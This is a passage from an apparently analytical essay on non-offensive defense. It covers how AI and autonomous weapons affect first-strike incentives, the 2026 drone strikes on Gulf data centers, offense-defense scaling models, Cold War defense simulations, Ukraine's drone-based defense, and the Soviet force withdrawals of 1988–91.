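Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry more about the effect of lower casualties. They argue that if machines replace soldiers, a government that starts a war will lose fewer of its own people and suffer less political damage, even if the weapons do no more harm to civilians than soldiers would. In the first-strike model, this reduces *a*, what a government loses by attacking. If *a* is 60 and *b*, what it loses by being struck first, is 50, the threshold is 120%, so even certainty of being attacked would not justify striking. If *a* falls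 to 30, the threshold drops to 60%.

However, machines would also save lives in the defending army, which reduces *b*. If both costs fall by half, the threshold returns to 120%. A first strike becomes more tempting only if machines reduce the cost of attacking by a larger proportion than the cost of being attacked. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not measure this effect in their position paper, so it is another conjecture. It seems most plausible in a war against a much weaker enemy without such machines, but a government that starts that kind of war is not acting out of fear of attack.

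Cyber operations give states a reason to move early. Many depend on a software flaw that the victim does not know about, and they may fail once the victim repairs it. A government that knows of such a flaw in its rival's air defenses has reason to use it on the first day of a war, if not before.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose when to strike and need only one success, while defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it. He also considered 48 propositions from other scholars about cyber conflict, including that cyber capabilities are likely to be first-strike weapons. He concluded that AI would strengthen some features of cyber conflict and weaken others, with no single answer on whether it favors attack or defense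 overall. He calls his evaluations preliminary and notes that cyber operations played a somewhat limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so a decisive cyber first strike is also a conjecture.

States also struggle to demonstrate restraint in cyberspace. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* argues that attack and defense require similar skills, so a military can concentrate on defense and stay ready to attack. That is good advice for a government deciding what to fund, but it also means a rival has little reason to trust that a cyber force is purely defensive.

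Finally, a government might start a preventive war because it expects AI to give a rival a decisive lead. Some leaders have encouraged this fear, including Vladimir Putin, who said that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world." The Belfer Center group cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled between 2022 and 2023, to $9.2 billion. Even if the rival's army is defensive, that does little to calm the fear, which is about what the rival will be able to do later.

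The hydrogen bomb is a partial precedent. Jervis quotes an American argument that catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got it first. Both countries soon had the bomb, and neither went to war to stop the other from getting it. One case proves little, especially since both countries already had atomic bombs, but war over a rival's AI is also only conjecture.

### Data centers, satellites and command networks

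AI makes it easier to follow the no-target principle at the front. A drone that carries its own perception model can recognize a tank without a link to headquarters, so a defender can hide thousands of such drones in barns and trucks. The onboard computer can be small. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Russia's Lancet attack drone tracks targets using an Nvidia module. The larger models that might analyze satellite images or plan operations are much harder to scatter because they usually run in data centers, which are large, fixed, and need a great deal of power.

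On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, and the Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

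Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes a statement from Amazon warning that recovery would be slow. Data centers in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed a cruise-missile strike in July on what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain.

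Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Iran targeted the data centers because the United States had made them useful to its military as well as to civilians. A news report, *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, says that the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on Amazon's cloud. The military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations, but the drone strikes disrupted banking, payments and food delivery.

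The attacks showed that drones can disable data centers for months and that a government at war may think data centers are worth hitting. The attacks are weak evidence about first strikes because they came after the war had begun and their military effect is unknown.

According to Jervis, a weapon creates pressure to strike early if it is easy to destroy in its base, but not if it is easy to destroy only after launch. Data centers are vulnerable where they stand, but the pressure they create depends on how an army uses them. If an army needs a data center to run its command system, losing it could cripple the army on the first day. If the data center only trains models that the army copies onto its drones, destroying it would delay the next generation of models but would not affect the drones already in the field. That is more a motive for preventive war than for a surprise attack in a crisis.

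Satellites are also hard to protect because they follow predictable orbits. A defender can use many small satellites instead of a few large ones and keep copies of its command software in several places, much as the spider-and-web model scattered its depots. This costs more and is somewhat less efficient. The shared data network in the American plan for NATO's eastern flank is worth attacking unless each country's forces can still fight when it fails.

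### First-strike incentives outside the land army

Most proposals for non-offensive defense concentrate on armies. Two countries could adopt it on land and still have reason to strike first with cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons or nuclear missiles. A land defense that relies heavily on satellites may even add to the incentive to strike first, since an invader would want to disable the satellites before crossing the border.

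Nuclear weapons are the most serious case, because mobile missiles and submarines would survive a first strike mainly by being hard to find. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning might help a state search surveillance data for them, and that autonomous vessels might follow submarines. Kallenborn describes a worst case in which networks of underwater sensors locate every missile submarine, so an attacker could destroy them all in a single strike.

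AI might not make a disarming strike feasible, because the attacker would have to process enormous amounts of data and track each launcher until a weapon reached it. A few surviving missiles could still destroy several cities. Nobody has shown that such a strike would work, but a state may react to the possibility. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a country fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation becomes, including automatic launch.

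"Defensive" also has a different meaning in a nuclear rivalry. Jervis explains that when both sides rely on retaliation, the threatening weapons are those that would protect a country from retaliation. A state that could intercept its rival's missiles or sink its submarines could attack with less fear of the response. A nationwide missile defense would therefore be threatening even though it could not seize territory, but interceptors that can stop only small drones don't raise this problem. A state could show restraint by giving up antisubmarine forces, but it may need them to protect its shipping.

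Conventional forces also affect nuclear risks. Horowitz and colleagues expect that a state that falls far behind in automated weapons may rely more on nuclear ones. Non-offensive defense should reduce this danger, because the weaker state has less to fear from a neighbor that is good at stopping invasions but cannot invade, though it does not protect the weaker state's submarines.

### Why AI might favor the defender

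Kallenborn gives several reasons why autonomous weapons might help defenders more than attackers. They should be cheaper than crewed weapons because they don't have to protect a crew, and the defender's should be cheaper still, since many don't need to move. Designers can also prepare the defender's weapons for a known battlefield, whereas an invader's have to work on unfamiliar ground. A system that recognizes a tank in sunshine may miss it in fog or snow, or behind a tree. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9 combat vehicle struggled to spot enemies more than about two kilometers away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving.

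Defenders can make these problems worse by changing the surroundings, for example with decoys. But their knowledge of the ground may not stay an advantage for long, because an invader with good reconnaissance can train its systems on images of the country it plans to attack.

Cogan and Panda make a similar argument about Taiwan in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*. They think drones can help Taiwan by increasing Chinese losses, complicating China's supply lines and making Beijing less certain beforehand of how a war would turn out. But to gain this advantage, Taiwan would have to buy drones at a reasonable cost, keep producing them under attack and overcome Chinese countermeasures. China is also building up its own drone forces.

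### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. In their model of an invasion, the attacker can try to break through at a number of points along a border. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so he spreads his troops evenly, while the attacker masses his at a few. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, and the defender's natural advantage lets each of his soldiers stop more than one of the attacker's.

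Suppose there are ten points, each defender stops two attackers, and one unit of troops is the most that can fight at any point. With equal armies, the model gives these results:

| Size of each army | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Total force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

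At first, bigger armies help the attacker because he can push more troops through a thin line. As the armies keep growing, the defender fills the gaps and the attacker can no longer get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds five, the attacker will have, on average, 2.5 that the defender missed. If each finds all ten, the defender will have missed none. AI has become much better at finding flaws since 2019, which could eventually help defenders. But in their model a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, whereas in practice someone still has to repair it and update every affected machine.

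Defense wins in the end only if the defender can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense, because huge numbers of interceptors would get in one another's way. If so, adding weapons on both sides would keep favoring the attacker. Full coverage is more plausible with defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate their movements and deal with several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call it far from certain.

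This is fairly encouraging for non-offensive defense in the long run. Cheap autonomous weapons might let a country cover its territory as in the spider-and-web model, but with fewer soldiers. Before then, there could be a dangerous period in which adding drones on both sides favors the attacker.

The model does not include a surprise attack on the defender's forces before the battle. In the table, a defender with an army of 5 stops an equal attacker. If a surprise strike first cut the defender's army from 5 to 3, an attacker with 5 would break through with a force of 2, more than in any row of the table. A defender who relied on covering the whole border with drones would therefore have to scatter and hide them long before a crisis.

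## Can a defense without deep counterattack stop an invasion?

Advocates and critics of non-offensive defense disagree about how an invader would fare if he had no reason to fear for his own territory. Advocates predict that he would lose troops and speed as he advanced and stall near the border. Critics predict that he would mass his forces, break through somewhere and keep what he took, or else retreat to his untouched bases and try again. Most people on both sides accept counterattacks on the defender's own soil, but they disagree about whether the defender must also enter or strike the invader's country.

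The Winter War of 1939–40 gives some support to each prediction. For weeks, small Finnish infantry teams used their knowledge of the terrain and a deep system of field fortifications to hold off a much larger Soviet army. The Red Army then brought up fresh troops and far more artillery and broke through, and Finland had to give up territory. Unterseher puts Soviet casualties at over 200,000, about eight times Finland's. Finland lost the war but kept its independence. Whether a defense like this counts as stopping an invasion depends on whether a government wants to keep every town, keep its capital, or only make conquest require more losses than the invader will accept.

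### The Munich simulations

In the mid-1980s Hans Hofmann, Reiner Huber and Karl Steiger of the German military's Bundeswehr University in Munich used computers to compare how the new designs for "reactive" defenses, which wait for the attacker and wear him down, would cope with the first wave of a Warsaw Pact offensive. Conetta and Knight cited this study in support of the spider-and-web model.

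The battles were small, with a defending unit of about battalion size facing three Soviet regiments. The cavalry did much better than the infantry by one measure, how far the regiments advanced before the defenders wore them down. But the comparison was uneven, because the cavalry had artillery support from a division and a corps.

The Munich group also compared two infantry networks. Horst Afheldt's network spread its teams evenly over the country. The SAS network of 1984 had more troops, and their density increased toward the rear, so an attacker would meet more resistance the farther he went. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart had called this arrangement a "contracting funnel." According to Unterseher, the SAS network wore down the attackers significantly better than Afheldt's. Unterseher helped design the SAS network, so he is not a neutral source, but the result is unsurprising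 because that network put more defenders in the attacker's way.

Other tests suggest that the results depended heavily on the kind of attack. In 1976 the Bundeswehr's infantry school simulated a large Soviet artillery barrage. Infantry in ordinary trenches lost 30% of their strength, about the point at which analysts expect a unit to stop functioning, while squads with overhead cover lost 10%. Both did better than armored infantry vehicles, which had losses of up to 40%. But in 1985 the Dutch defense ministry reported that infantry attacks with artillery support could severely weaken a defense designed mainly to kill tanks.

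### From one battle to a whole front

The Munich simulations were relevant to what German analysts called the defense efficiency hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a force built only for defense will defend better, for the same money, than one that must also be able to attack. Huber explained in 1987 that if the hypothesis is true, governments have military and economic reasons to restructure their armies, whatever they think of their rivals.

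Huber and Linnenkamp later argued that success in battalion-level battles did not carry over to the defense of Central Europe as a whole. Most of the designs were essentially static, so a government would have needed an unfavorably large number of static units to replace each mobile one.

The figures in the SAS plan show how this could happen. The plan put three infantry battalions in each 12-kilometer sector of the web's front half and six more behind them in the back half. With 50 sectors, that made 450 battalions. If the Warsaw Pact had attacked through five sectors, it would have met 45 battalions, while the other 405 would have been in sectors that were not under attack. The SAS recognized this problem and addressed it by relying on reservists, who cost much less than full-time soldiers while they wait.

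A simple formula shows what the problem does to the exchange rate between static and mobile units. Let *f* be the share of static battalions that can take part in the fight, and *m* the share of mobile battalions that reach it in time. Let *e* be the value of a static battalion in battle, measured in mobile battalions. The number of static battalions needed to replace one mobile battalion is

*m* / (*e* × *f*)

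Suppose that a static battalion is worth two mobile ones where it fights (*e* = 2), that 60% of the mobile battalions arrive in time (*m* = 0.6), and that *f* is 10%, as in the example. (The first two numbers are invented.) The defender then needs 0.6 / (2 × 0.1) = 3 static battalions to replace each mobile one. Across the whole front, a static battalion is therefore worth a third of a mobile one, and it is the better purchase if it costs less than a third as much. The battalion-level simulations could estimate *e*, but not *f* or *m*.

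Longer-range weapons raise *f*. If the battalions in the sectors on either side of each attack can also hit the invader, 15 of the 50 sectors take part instead of five. That raises the share to 30%, at which point one static battalion replaces one mobile battalion. A drone trailing 20 kilometers of cable could reach the invader from many positions in a neighboring sector. In the late 1980s, the SAS had already dropped the idea of covering the country with short-range antitank missiles and was relying more on fiber-optic weapons that neighboring units could use to help one another.

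NATO's planners called their version of the problem the force-to-space ratio. In 1988 Stephen Flanagan and Andrew Hamilton calculated that the alliance needed the equivalent of 40 divisions to hold the central front and would have had only 43 to 45 before American reserves arrived. Conetta and Knight objected that such estimates took NATO's organization for granted. They borrowed Liddell Hart's distinction between the troops needed to hold one stretch under attack and those needed for the whole front. The number needed for the whole front depends largely on how soon the defender recognizes the main attack and how fast he can respond compared with the attacker's advance.

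Analysts at the time had no good way to settle the argument. Biddle thought the standard equations of combat were most useful for small local fights and least useful for whole campaigns. Romero (1991), in *A New Approach for the Design and Evaluation of Land Defense Concepts*, a RAND study for the US Army, found few rigorous methods for comparing defense plans, so he built a model. The user set how far the enemy could advance and how many enemy units the defenders had to destroy, and the model estimated the troops and supplies each plan would need. Romero recommended plans that remained affordable under many assumptions, which is a sensible test for an untried army. But his model used simple combat equations and average conditions, and he described it as experimental.

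Charles Knight was more hopeful about models. The Project on Defense Alternatives page *confidence building defense* summarizes his 1988 paper, in which he argued that nobody could predict the outcome of a war between the balanced armies then facing each other in Germany, because small changes in a simulation led to very different results. He wanted analysts to look for armies that produced stable outcomes instead. This is a useful way to compare designs, but a simulation can also produce a stable result because the model leaves something out.

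### Ukraine's defense since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the largest modern test of defense against a land invasion. The European Policy Centre's *Europe may be closer to deterrence than it realises* notes that most analysts gave Russia an overwhelming advantage, and that four years later it had not achieved its main political aims. The advantage was mainly in equipment. Russia had more than 1,300 tactical combat aircraft to Ukraine's hundred or so, and it fired several times as many shells. But at the start it had about 240,000 to 250,000 deployable ground troops, and Ukraine had about 250,000 soldiers and national guards, with a large pool of reservists. The war therefore provides little evidence about whether a defender can hold against three times as many soldiers.

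After the first months, the front in Ukraine moved little for long periods. *Ukraine has changed the math of the war*, a 2026 analysis on the Ukrainian site Texty, describes 2024 as the first year since July 2022 in which Russian forces advanced slowly. They took about 3,600 square kilometers, or 0.6% of the country, without a breakthrough. By the summer of 2026 their advance had slowed, while 30,000 to 33,000 of their soldiers were being killed or wounded each month.

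At Russia's average 2024 pace of 300 square kilometers a month, the later casualty rate would mean roughly 100 to 110 casualties for each square kilometer gained. The advance in 2026 was slower, so the actual number was higher. If the pace had fallen by half, for example, it would have been 200 to 220. The casualty figures are Ukrainian, and armies often overestimate enemy losses, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

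Within about 30 kilometers of the front, in what Texty's analysis calls the kill zone, so many drones now watch and attack that almost any group of troops or vehicles becomes a target. Isolated foxholes with very few soldiers and enormous gaps between them have replaced the old line of platoon and company strongpoints. Large armored assaults have almost disappeared too.

Advocates of non-offensive defense see much of their own thinking in how Ukraine fights. PDA states that Ukraine's army has successfully used some of the main elements of a confidence-building defense. Its dispersal, depth and cable-guided drones all resemble the SAS plan. They are even closer to the group's work after 1990, which gave up most of the infantry in the web because soldiers were becoming scarce, and relied on sensors, barriers, hidden depots and long-range fire. But Ukraine adopted these methods under pressure,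 without adopting the rest of the theory.

The war also suggests that holding an active front for years takes far more weapons than the designers of such a defense expected. Unterseher's plan for Ukraine would cover 500,000 square kilometers with 540 guns and rocket launchers using precision ammunition. Ukraine aimed to produce 1 million drones in 2024, 4 million in 2025 and 7 million in 2026.

### Drones, mines, artillery and manpower

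Drones carried out 60% of Ukraine's battlefield strikes in 2024, according to the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, and they get most of the credit for stopping Russian attacks. Their share of Russian losses could be higher or lower than 60%. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of artillery shells, so some drones did work that artillery would otherwise have done.

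Artillery still matters in Ukraine, but cheap drones have taken over much of its shorter-range work. According to *Ukraine has changed the math of the war*, the shells Ukraine still wants are those that reach 35 to 40 kilometers, cluster munitions, and shells that scatter mines.

The effect of mines is harder to measure because when a mine stops a vehicle and a drone then destroys it, observers usually credit the drone, even though it might have missed a moving target. The best evidence for mines is Ukraine's failed attempt in the summer of 2023 to break through prepared Russian lines in the south. Dense minefields slowed the armored columns while artillery, helicopters and drones hit them. Russia had far fewer drones then than it did later, so mines and prepared positions could stop an armored offensive before the kill zone existed.

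The clearest evidence that drones can replace soldiers comes from comparing 2024 with 2026. Ukraine had fewer troops on the front line in 2026, yet it held and inflicted heavier losses. Western analysts had privately predicted, from old ratios of soldiers to kilometers of front, that Ukraine would collapse in 2024. Its survival supports Conetta and Knight's view that the number of soldiers an army needs per kilometer depends on how it fights. But much else changed between those years. European governments largely replaced American military aid, Ukraine began using drones to shoot down drones, and Russian troops lost access to the Starlink satellite network in February 2026.

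The effects also depend on one another. Mines slow a column, sensors find it, drones and guns destroy it, and infantry keep the survivors from establishing positions. Nobody can therefore divide the credit among them into percentages that add up to 100.

### How attackers still gain ground

Drones also help attackers. In 2024 and 2025, Russian drone crews hunted the vehicles Ukraine used to supply its forward positions and evacuate the wounded. Troops who cannot get food, ammunition or relief may have to abandon a position even if no one assaults it. Ukraine responded with ground robots, which carried out more than 66,300 missions between January and July 2026. It also reported destroying 260,000 Russian drones of all types in those seven months, or more than 1,200 a day. A defender who relies on drones therefore also has to defeat the attacker's drones.

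Thin lines are also vulnerable to infiltration. In 2025 Russian commanders relied on groups of one to four soldiers trying to slip through the gaps on foot. Many died, but those who got through could gather behind the foxholes and attack supply routes or drone crews. This is a slower version of the infantry assault that worried Conetta and Knight in 1990. In the SAS plan, mobile battalions would have rushed to reinforce the web. On a battlefield where any column of vehicles attracts drones, fewer of those battalions would arrive, and *m* would fall.

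Russian aircraft release glide bombs from dozens of kilometers away, often beyond the reach of Ukraine's air defenses. These heavy winged bombs can destroy fortified positions that a small drone could not. Dispersing troops limits the damage because each bomb hits fewer people, but stopping the bombing requires either air defenses that can reach the planes or attacks on their bases, many of which are in Russia.

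Defenders can also retake ground. In September 2022 Ukraine recovered a large area near Kharkiv in a few days, on a part of the front that Russia had left thinly defended. Accurate artillery fire hit headquarters and supplies, then light infantry in off-road vehicles moved through the gaps while armored units guarded their flanks. Ukraine reported retaking territory again in 2026, which counts against the idea that drones have made all attacks hopeless. These recoveries also weaken the objection that a country without an army built for invasion cannot recover lost land. But the failure of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive suggests that recovery is much harder once the invader has dug in.

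### Front-line defense or deep strikes?

Ukraine did not follow the rule against deep counterattack that advocates of non-offensive defense propose. In August 2024 its troops invaded Russia's Kursk region, and Russia had driven nearly all of them out by the following spring. Ukrainian drones and missiles have hit Russian refineries, factories, depots and airfields, including the bomber bases attacked in Operation Spider's Web in 2025. A critic can reasonably ask whether the front would have held without these attacks.

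Defensive strikes on occupied territory can require as much range as strikes on the invader's own country, so distance alone does not distinguish them. Ukraine often hits roads, depots and air defenses far behind the front in occupied Ukraine. By 2026 it was using drones with satellite links to try to cut off supplies to Russian troops in the occupied south and east. A strike on a depot in Crimea may cover more distance than one on a Russian town near the border, but it lands on Ukrainian territory. A strict ban on hitting the invader's country would have allowed the strike in Crimea but not the one in Russia. Ukraine would still have needed long-range weapons, and Russia could not be sure that Ukraine would use them only on occupied territory.

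*Ukraine has changed the math of the war* attributes the slower Russian advance mainly to robotic weapons at and near the front, supported by European money and arms. It considers the strikes behind the front important too. But it finds that all the damage Ukraine has done, including deep inside Russia, has not persuaded Moscow to end the war on terms Ukraine could accept. Russia also responded to the deep strikes by attacking Ukrainian ports, arms factories and infrastructure.

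Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by the French Institute of International Relations, see more value in deep strikes. They describe a campaign of repeated attacks that disrupts Russian supplies and the formation of new units, and forces Russia to defend a huge area constantly. This resembles Samuel Huntington's argument for threatening Eastern Europe, because an air-defense battery guarding a refinery cannot protect troops in Donetsk. Ukraine gets this effect with cheap drones and a few scarce missiles, without sending tanks across the border.

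In 2024, Unterseher was skeptical of deep strikes and preferred "shallow" ones, using artillery with a range of about 70 kilometers against targets that directly affect the fighting. He gave the example of a $1.5 million guided weapon destroying a $250,000 fuel depot that the enemy could rebuild in a week. He also noted that German arms production peaked in 1944 despite Allied bombing. His cost example is weaker now that Ukraine builds much cheaper long-range drones. The comparison with Germany is still relevant, although production might have risen further without the bombing.

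The timing of events in Ukraine gives only limited support to the idea that deep strikes help stop an invasion. Ukraine struck targets in Russia fairly rarely until early 2024, and the front moved little from late 2022 until then. Russia began to advance again in 2024, as Ukraine was striking Russia more often. The advance slowed in 2026, when strikes at every distance and the number of drones at the front were increasing. This suggests that a front can hold for long periods without deep strikes, and that deep strikes alone cannot hold it. It does not prove that they failed, since their effects may take a long time to reach the front and Ukraine was short of soldiers and shells in 2024.

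The strongest argument for deep strikes is therefore the threat from glide bombs, because a defender may have no other affordable way to protect its troops from aircraft based in Russia. The argument for attacks meant to break the enemy's economy or will is weaker. But even a perfect front-line defense would leave a country open to bombardment, which has badly damaged Ukraine's power stations and ports while its front has held.

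### Would the result apply elsewhere?

Ukraine had help that another defender might not get. The United States gave it $34–35 billion in weapons and ammunition from 2022 to 2024, and Russia could not attack the countries that sent aid without risking a wider war. Ukraine also depends on foreign satellites, and Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that it could not keep fighting at its present pace without commercial satellite services. The front therefore held partly because of foreign resources, though the satellite services do not make Ukraine's army more able to invade.

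A European alliance would start with more resources. Giltner (2025), in *Their Own Two Feet*, the Cato Institute's case for a defensive NATO doctrine, counts on Europe's economic and military advantages over Russia. That is plausible in a long war, but less reassuring for Estonia. Ukraine lost an area far larger than Estonia in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, and Estonia has much less room to lose ground while its allies organize.

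EPC argues that Europe only has to promise Russia a war it cannot win, which does not require matching Russia's forces. This is a lower standard than stopping an army within 45 kilometers of the border, which the SAS claimed its web could do. Ukraine has met the lower standard so far, but not the SAS standard. Texty warns that what looks acceptable to the rest of Europe may not be acceptable to the country doing the fighting, which keeps losing people and infrastructure even if its army does not collapse.

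### Pilots and autonomy

Ukraine's drone defense still relies mostly on people rather than AI. Pilots steered its first mass-produced attack drones by radio, watching video from the drone. The fiber-optic drones that spread in 2024 don't need AI either. When a drone does have AI guidance, the AI usually takes over only for the last part of the flight.

Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI in this war has mostly assisted people. It recognizes and tracks targets, corrects routes, and sorts drone video and satellite images so that commanders can decide sooner, while people keep control of decisions to kill. The researchers judged small teams of people and machines more practical than autonomous swarms because communications and software were not reliable enough. These findings date from February 2026, and the technology is changing quickly. The researchers called ground robots experimental,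 but by the summer Ukraine was using them for thousands of missions a month.

The front has therefore held without large numbers of fully autonomous weapons. This should encourage advocates of non-offensive defense, since it suggests that a country could build a dense drone defense and still require a person to approve each attack. But such a defense needs many people. Seven million drones a year is about 19,000 a day, and someone has to prepare and launch them and fly those that need a pilot. Ukraine has struggled to find enough soldiers and to relieve those at the front. With more autonomy it would need fewer pilots, but it would still need infantry to hold the ground.

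### What evidence would settle the question

Detailed records from the front would help most. They would need to show, for each week and sector, how much ground changed hands, how many troops, mines, shells and drones each side used, and which supplies got through. Researchers could then check whether Russian units fired less or advanced more slowly after strikes on depots in Russia, and compare this with the effect of strikes in occupied Ukraine. The Starlink cutoff is useful because it happened at a known time and was not a strike. If Russian attacks slowed sharply in the following weeks, the loss of communications explains some of the defensive success that people now attribute to drones or deep strikes.

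Russian military files could show why commanders halted particular offensives, how many air-defense units left the front to guard refineries and airfields, and whether glide-bomb attacks declined after strikes on air bases. Historians learned a great deal about the Warsaw Pact from East German archives, but only after East Germany collapsed.

The other missing piece is a simulation of the whole front, a kind nobody had in the 1980s. Two armies with the same budget, one with deep-strike weapons and the other with more mines, drones and infantry, would each face the same invader. Analysts could calibrate the model on the war up to 2024, then test its predictions against events in 2025 and 2026. They would also have to vary the size of the country, the amount of outside help and the number of glide bombs. If the army without deep strikes held about as well in most of these cases, the defense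 efficiency hypothesis would have much stronger support. If it held only until the invader regrouped or brought up more aircraft, the critics would have been right that a defender needs to strike the invader's bases.

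## Did defensive restructuring reduce fear of attack?

The war in Ukraine provides evidence about whether a defense can hold, but little about whether a defensive army makes a rival less afraid. The best evidence on that question comes from the Soviet Union, which between 1988 and 1991 withdrew and reorganized much of the army NATO feared most. The case is hard to interpret because communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed during the withdrawal.

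### How Western ideas reached Moscow

Soviet experts met Western advocates of non-offensive defense through Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with arms control. Anders Boserup, Robert Neild and Albrecht von Müller led its working group on the subject. In *Confining the military to defense as a route to disarmament*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that he learned of the idea from them in Budapest in June 1986 and invited them to a scientists' forum in Moscow in February 1987. Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director of a Moscow institute that advised the government on the United States, urged von Hippel to include the idea in his report on the forum to Mikhail Gorbachev. In October 1987, von Hippel and the three working group leaders wrote to Gorbachev about non-offensive defense, and they received a positive reply a month later.

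Another channel ran through Bonn. In *Pleasant Lunches*, Unterseher (2018) recounted his dealings with Soviet diplomats and analysts in these years. In January 1987, a Soviet attaché invited him to lunch and asked for unpublished work on restructuring armies. Unterseher guessed, correctly, that the man also worked for the KGB, but he handed over the papers because he used only open sources and wanted analysts in Moscow to read them. In *Beyond pleasant lunches*, Knight (2026) tried to find out where Unterseher's papers went. Knight thinks the request came from Kokoshin or from Lev Mendelevich, a foreign ministry official who had collected such literature as ambassador to Denmark, but could not establish which.

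The most direct evidence of influence comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who interviewed Kokoshin in Moscow in November 1990 and reported that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced Kokoshin's views. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista concluded more generally that international networks of scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In 1988, Kokoshin and Major General Valentin Larionov published an article that mentioned Western specialists who wanted NATO to make unilateral cuts and hoped Moscow would respond in kind. At home, the two men promoted the ideas of Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet general who had argued for strategic defense in the 1920s. Knight considers this shrewd because many Soviet officers had fought the Germans and would have distrusted a German idea.

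The evidence does not show that Western theories shaped Gorbachev's own decision to cut the army. Knight, a friend and collaborator of Unterseher, found no clear evidence that Kokoshin or Larionov briefed Gorbachev personally. Gorbachev also had a strong reason for the cuts regardless of those theories, since the military was consuming 15–25% of the Soviet economy. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989) concluded that the Soviet doctrine of "reasonable sufficiency" served mainly to strengthen Gorbachev's control over military spending.

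The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, whom Knight quotes, argued that Gorbachev took up Western ideas because they gave him the coherent policy he needed. Soviet civilian experts had been hostile to them before Gorbachev came to power. He also went much further than his Western contacts had suggested. Von Hippel thinks participants in a Moscow workshop in May 1987 proposed a unilateral cut of only 1,000 tanks. The economy therefore better explains why Gorbachev cut his forces, but Western ideas may have influenced which ones he cut.

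### What Gorbachev withdrew

Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks, as well as assault-landing and river-crossing units. The remaining divisions would be restructured to become "unambiguously defensive." Moscow later raised the planned tank cut to 5,300 by including its forces in Poland.

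The National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990), a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, gave these figures for the planned cuts in Central Europe:

| Soviet forces in Central Europe | Before | To be withdrawn | Remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank and infantry divisions | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| Tanks | 10,600 | 5,300 | 5,300 | 50% |
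| Combat aircraft | 1,600 | 320 | 1,280 | 20% |
| Troops | 600,000 | 50,000 | 550,000 | 8% |

Much of the publicity went to the overall cut of 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces. Skeptics in the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that Moscow would still have more than twice as many troops as the United States, and that the cuts might fall on construction brigades. These were reasonable doubts about the total, but the cuts in Central Europe were more convincing because they removed half the tanks while leaving most of the soldiers.

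The Soviet army also reorganized the divisions that stayed. A typical motorized infantry division in Eastern Europe went from 260 or 277 tanks to 155. The council's analysts thought the new infantry divisions were well suited to defense but not organized for large attacks or counterattacks. The new tank divisions, with 250 tanks each, were better than the old ones at holding ground but could still attack in strength.

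The river-crossing units mattered because a Soviet army heading for the Channel would have had to cross the Weser and the Rhine, probably after NATO had blown up the bridges. Assault-landing troops could seize a crossing ahead of the main force, and assault-crossing units could get tanks over a river under fire. An army defending East Germany would already control the local roads and bridges. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* called the withdrawal of these units perhaps the most important part of the announcement. The withdrawal resembles Møller's "missing link" design.

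Withdrawing these units was also better evidence of Soviet intentions than the total. Suppose a Western government thinks there is a 30% chance that Moscow wants to live in peace. It also thinks a peaceful Moscow would make a particular cut with a probability of 60%, and an aggressive one with a probability of 10%. After seeing the cut, it should put the chance that Moscow is peaceful at

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

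If an aggressive Moscow had a 50% chance of making the cut, the answer is only 34%. (All these numbers are invented.) A large troop cut proves little about a government's intentions, because a government short of money may make one whatever it intends. Disbanding a few bridging battalions is stronger evidence of peaceful intentions, because it saves hardly any money and a government planning an invasion would want to keep them.

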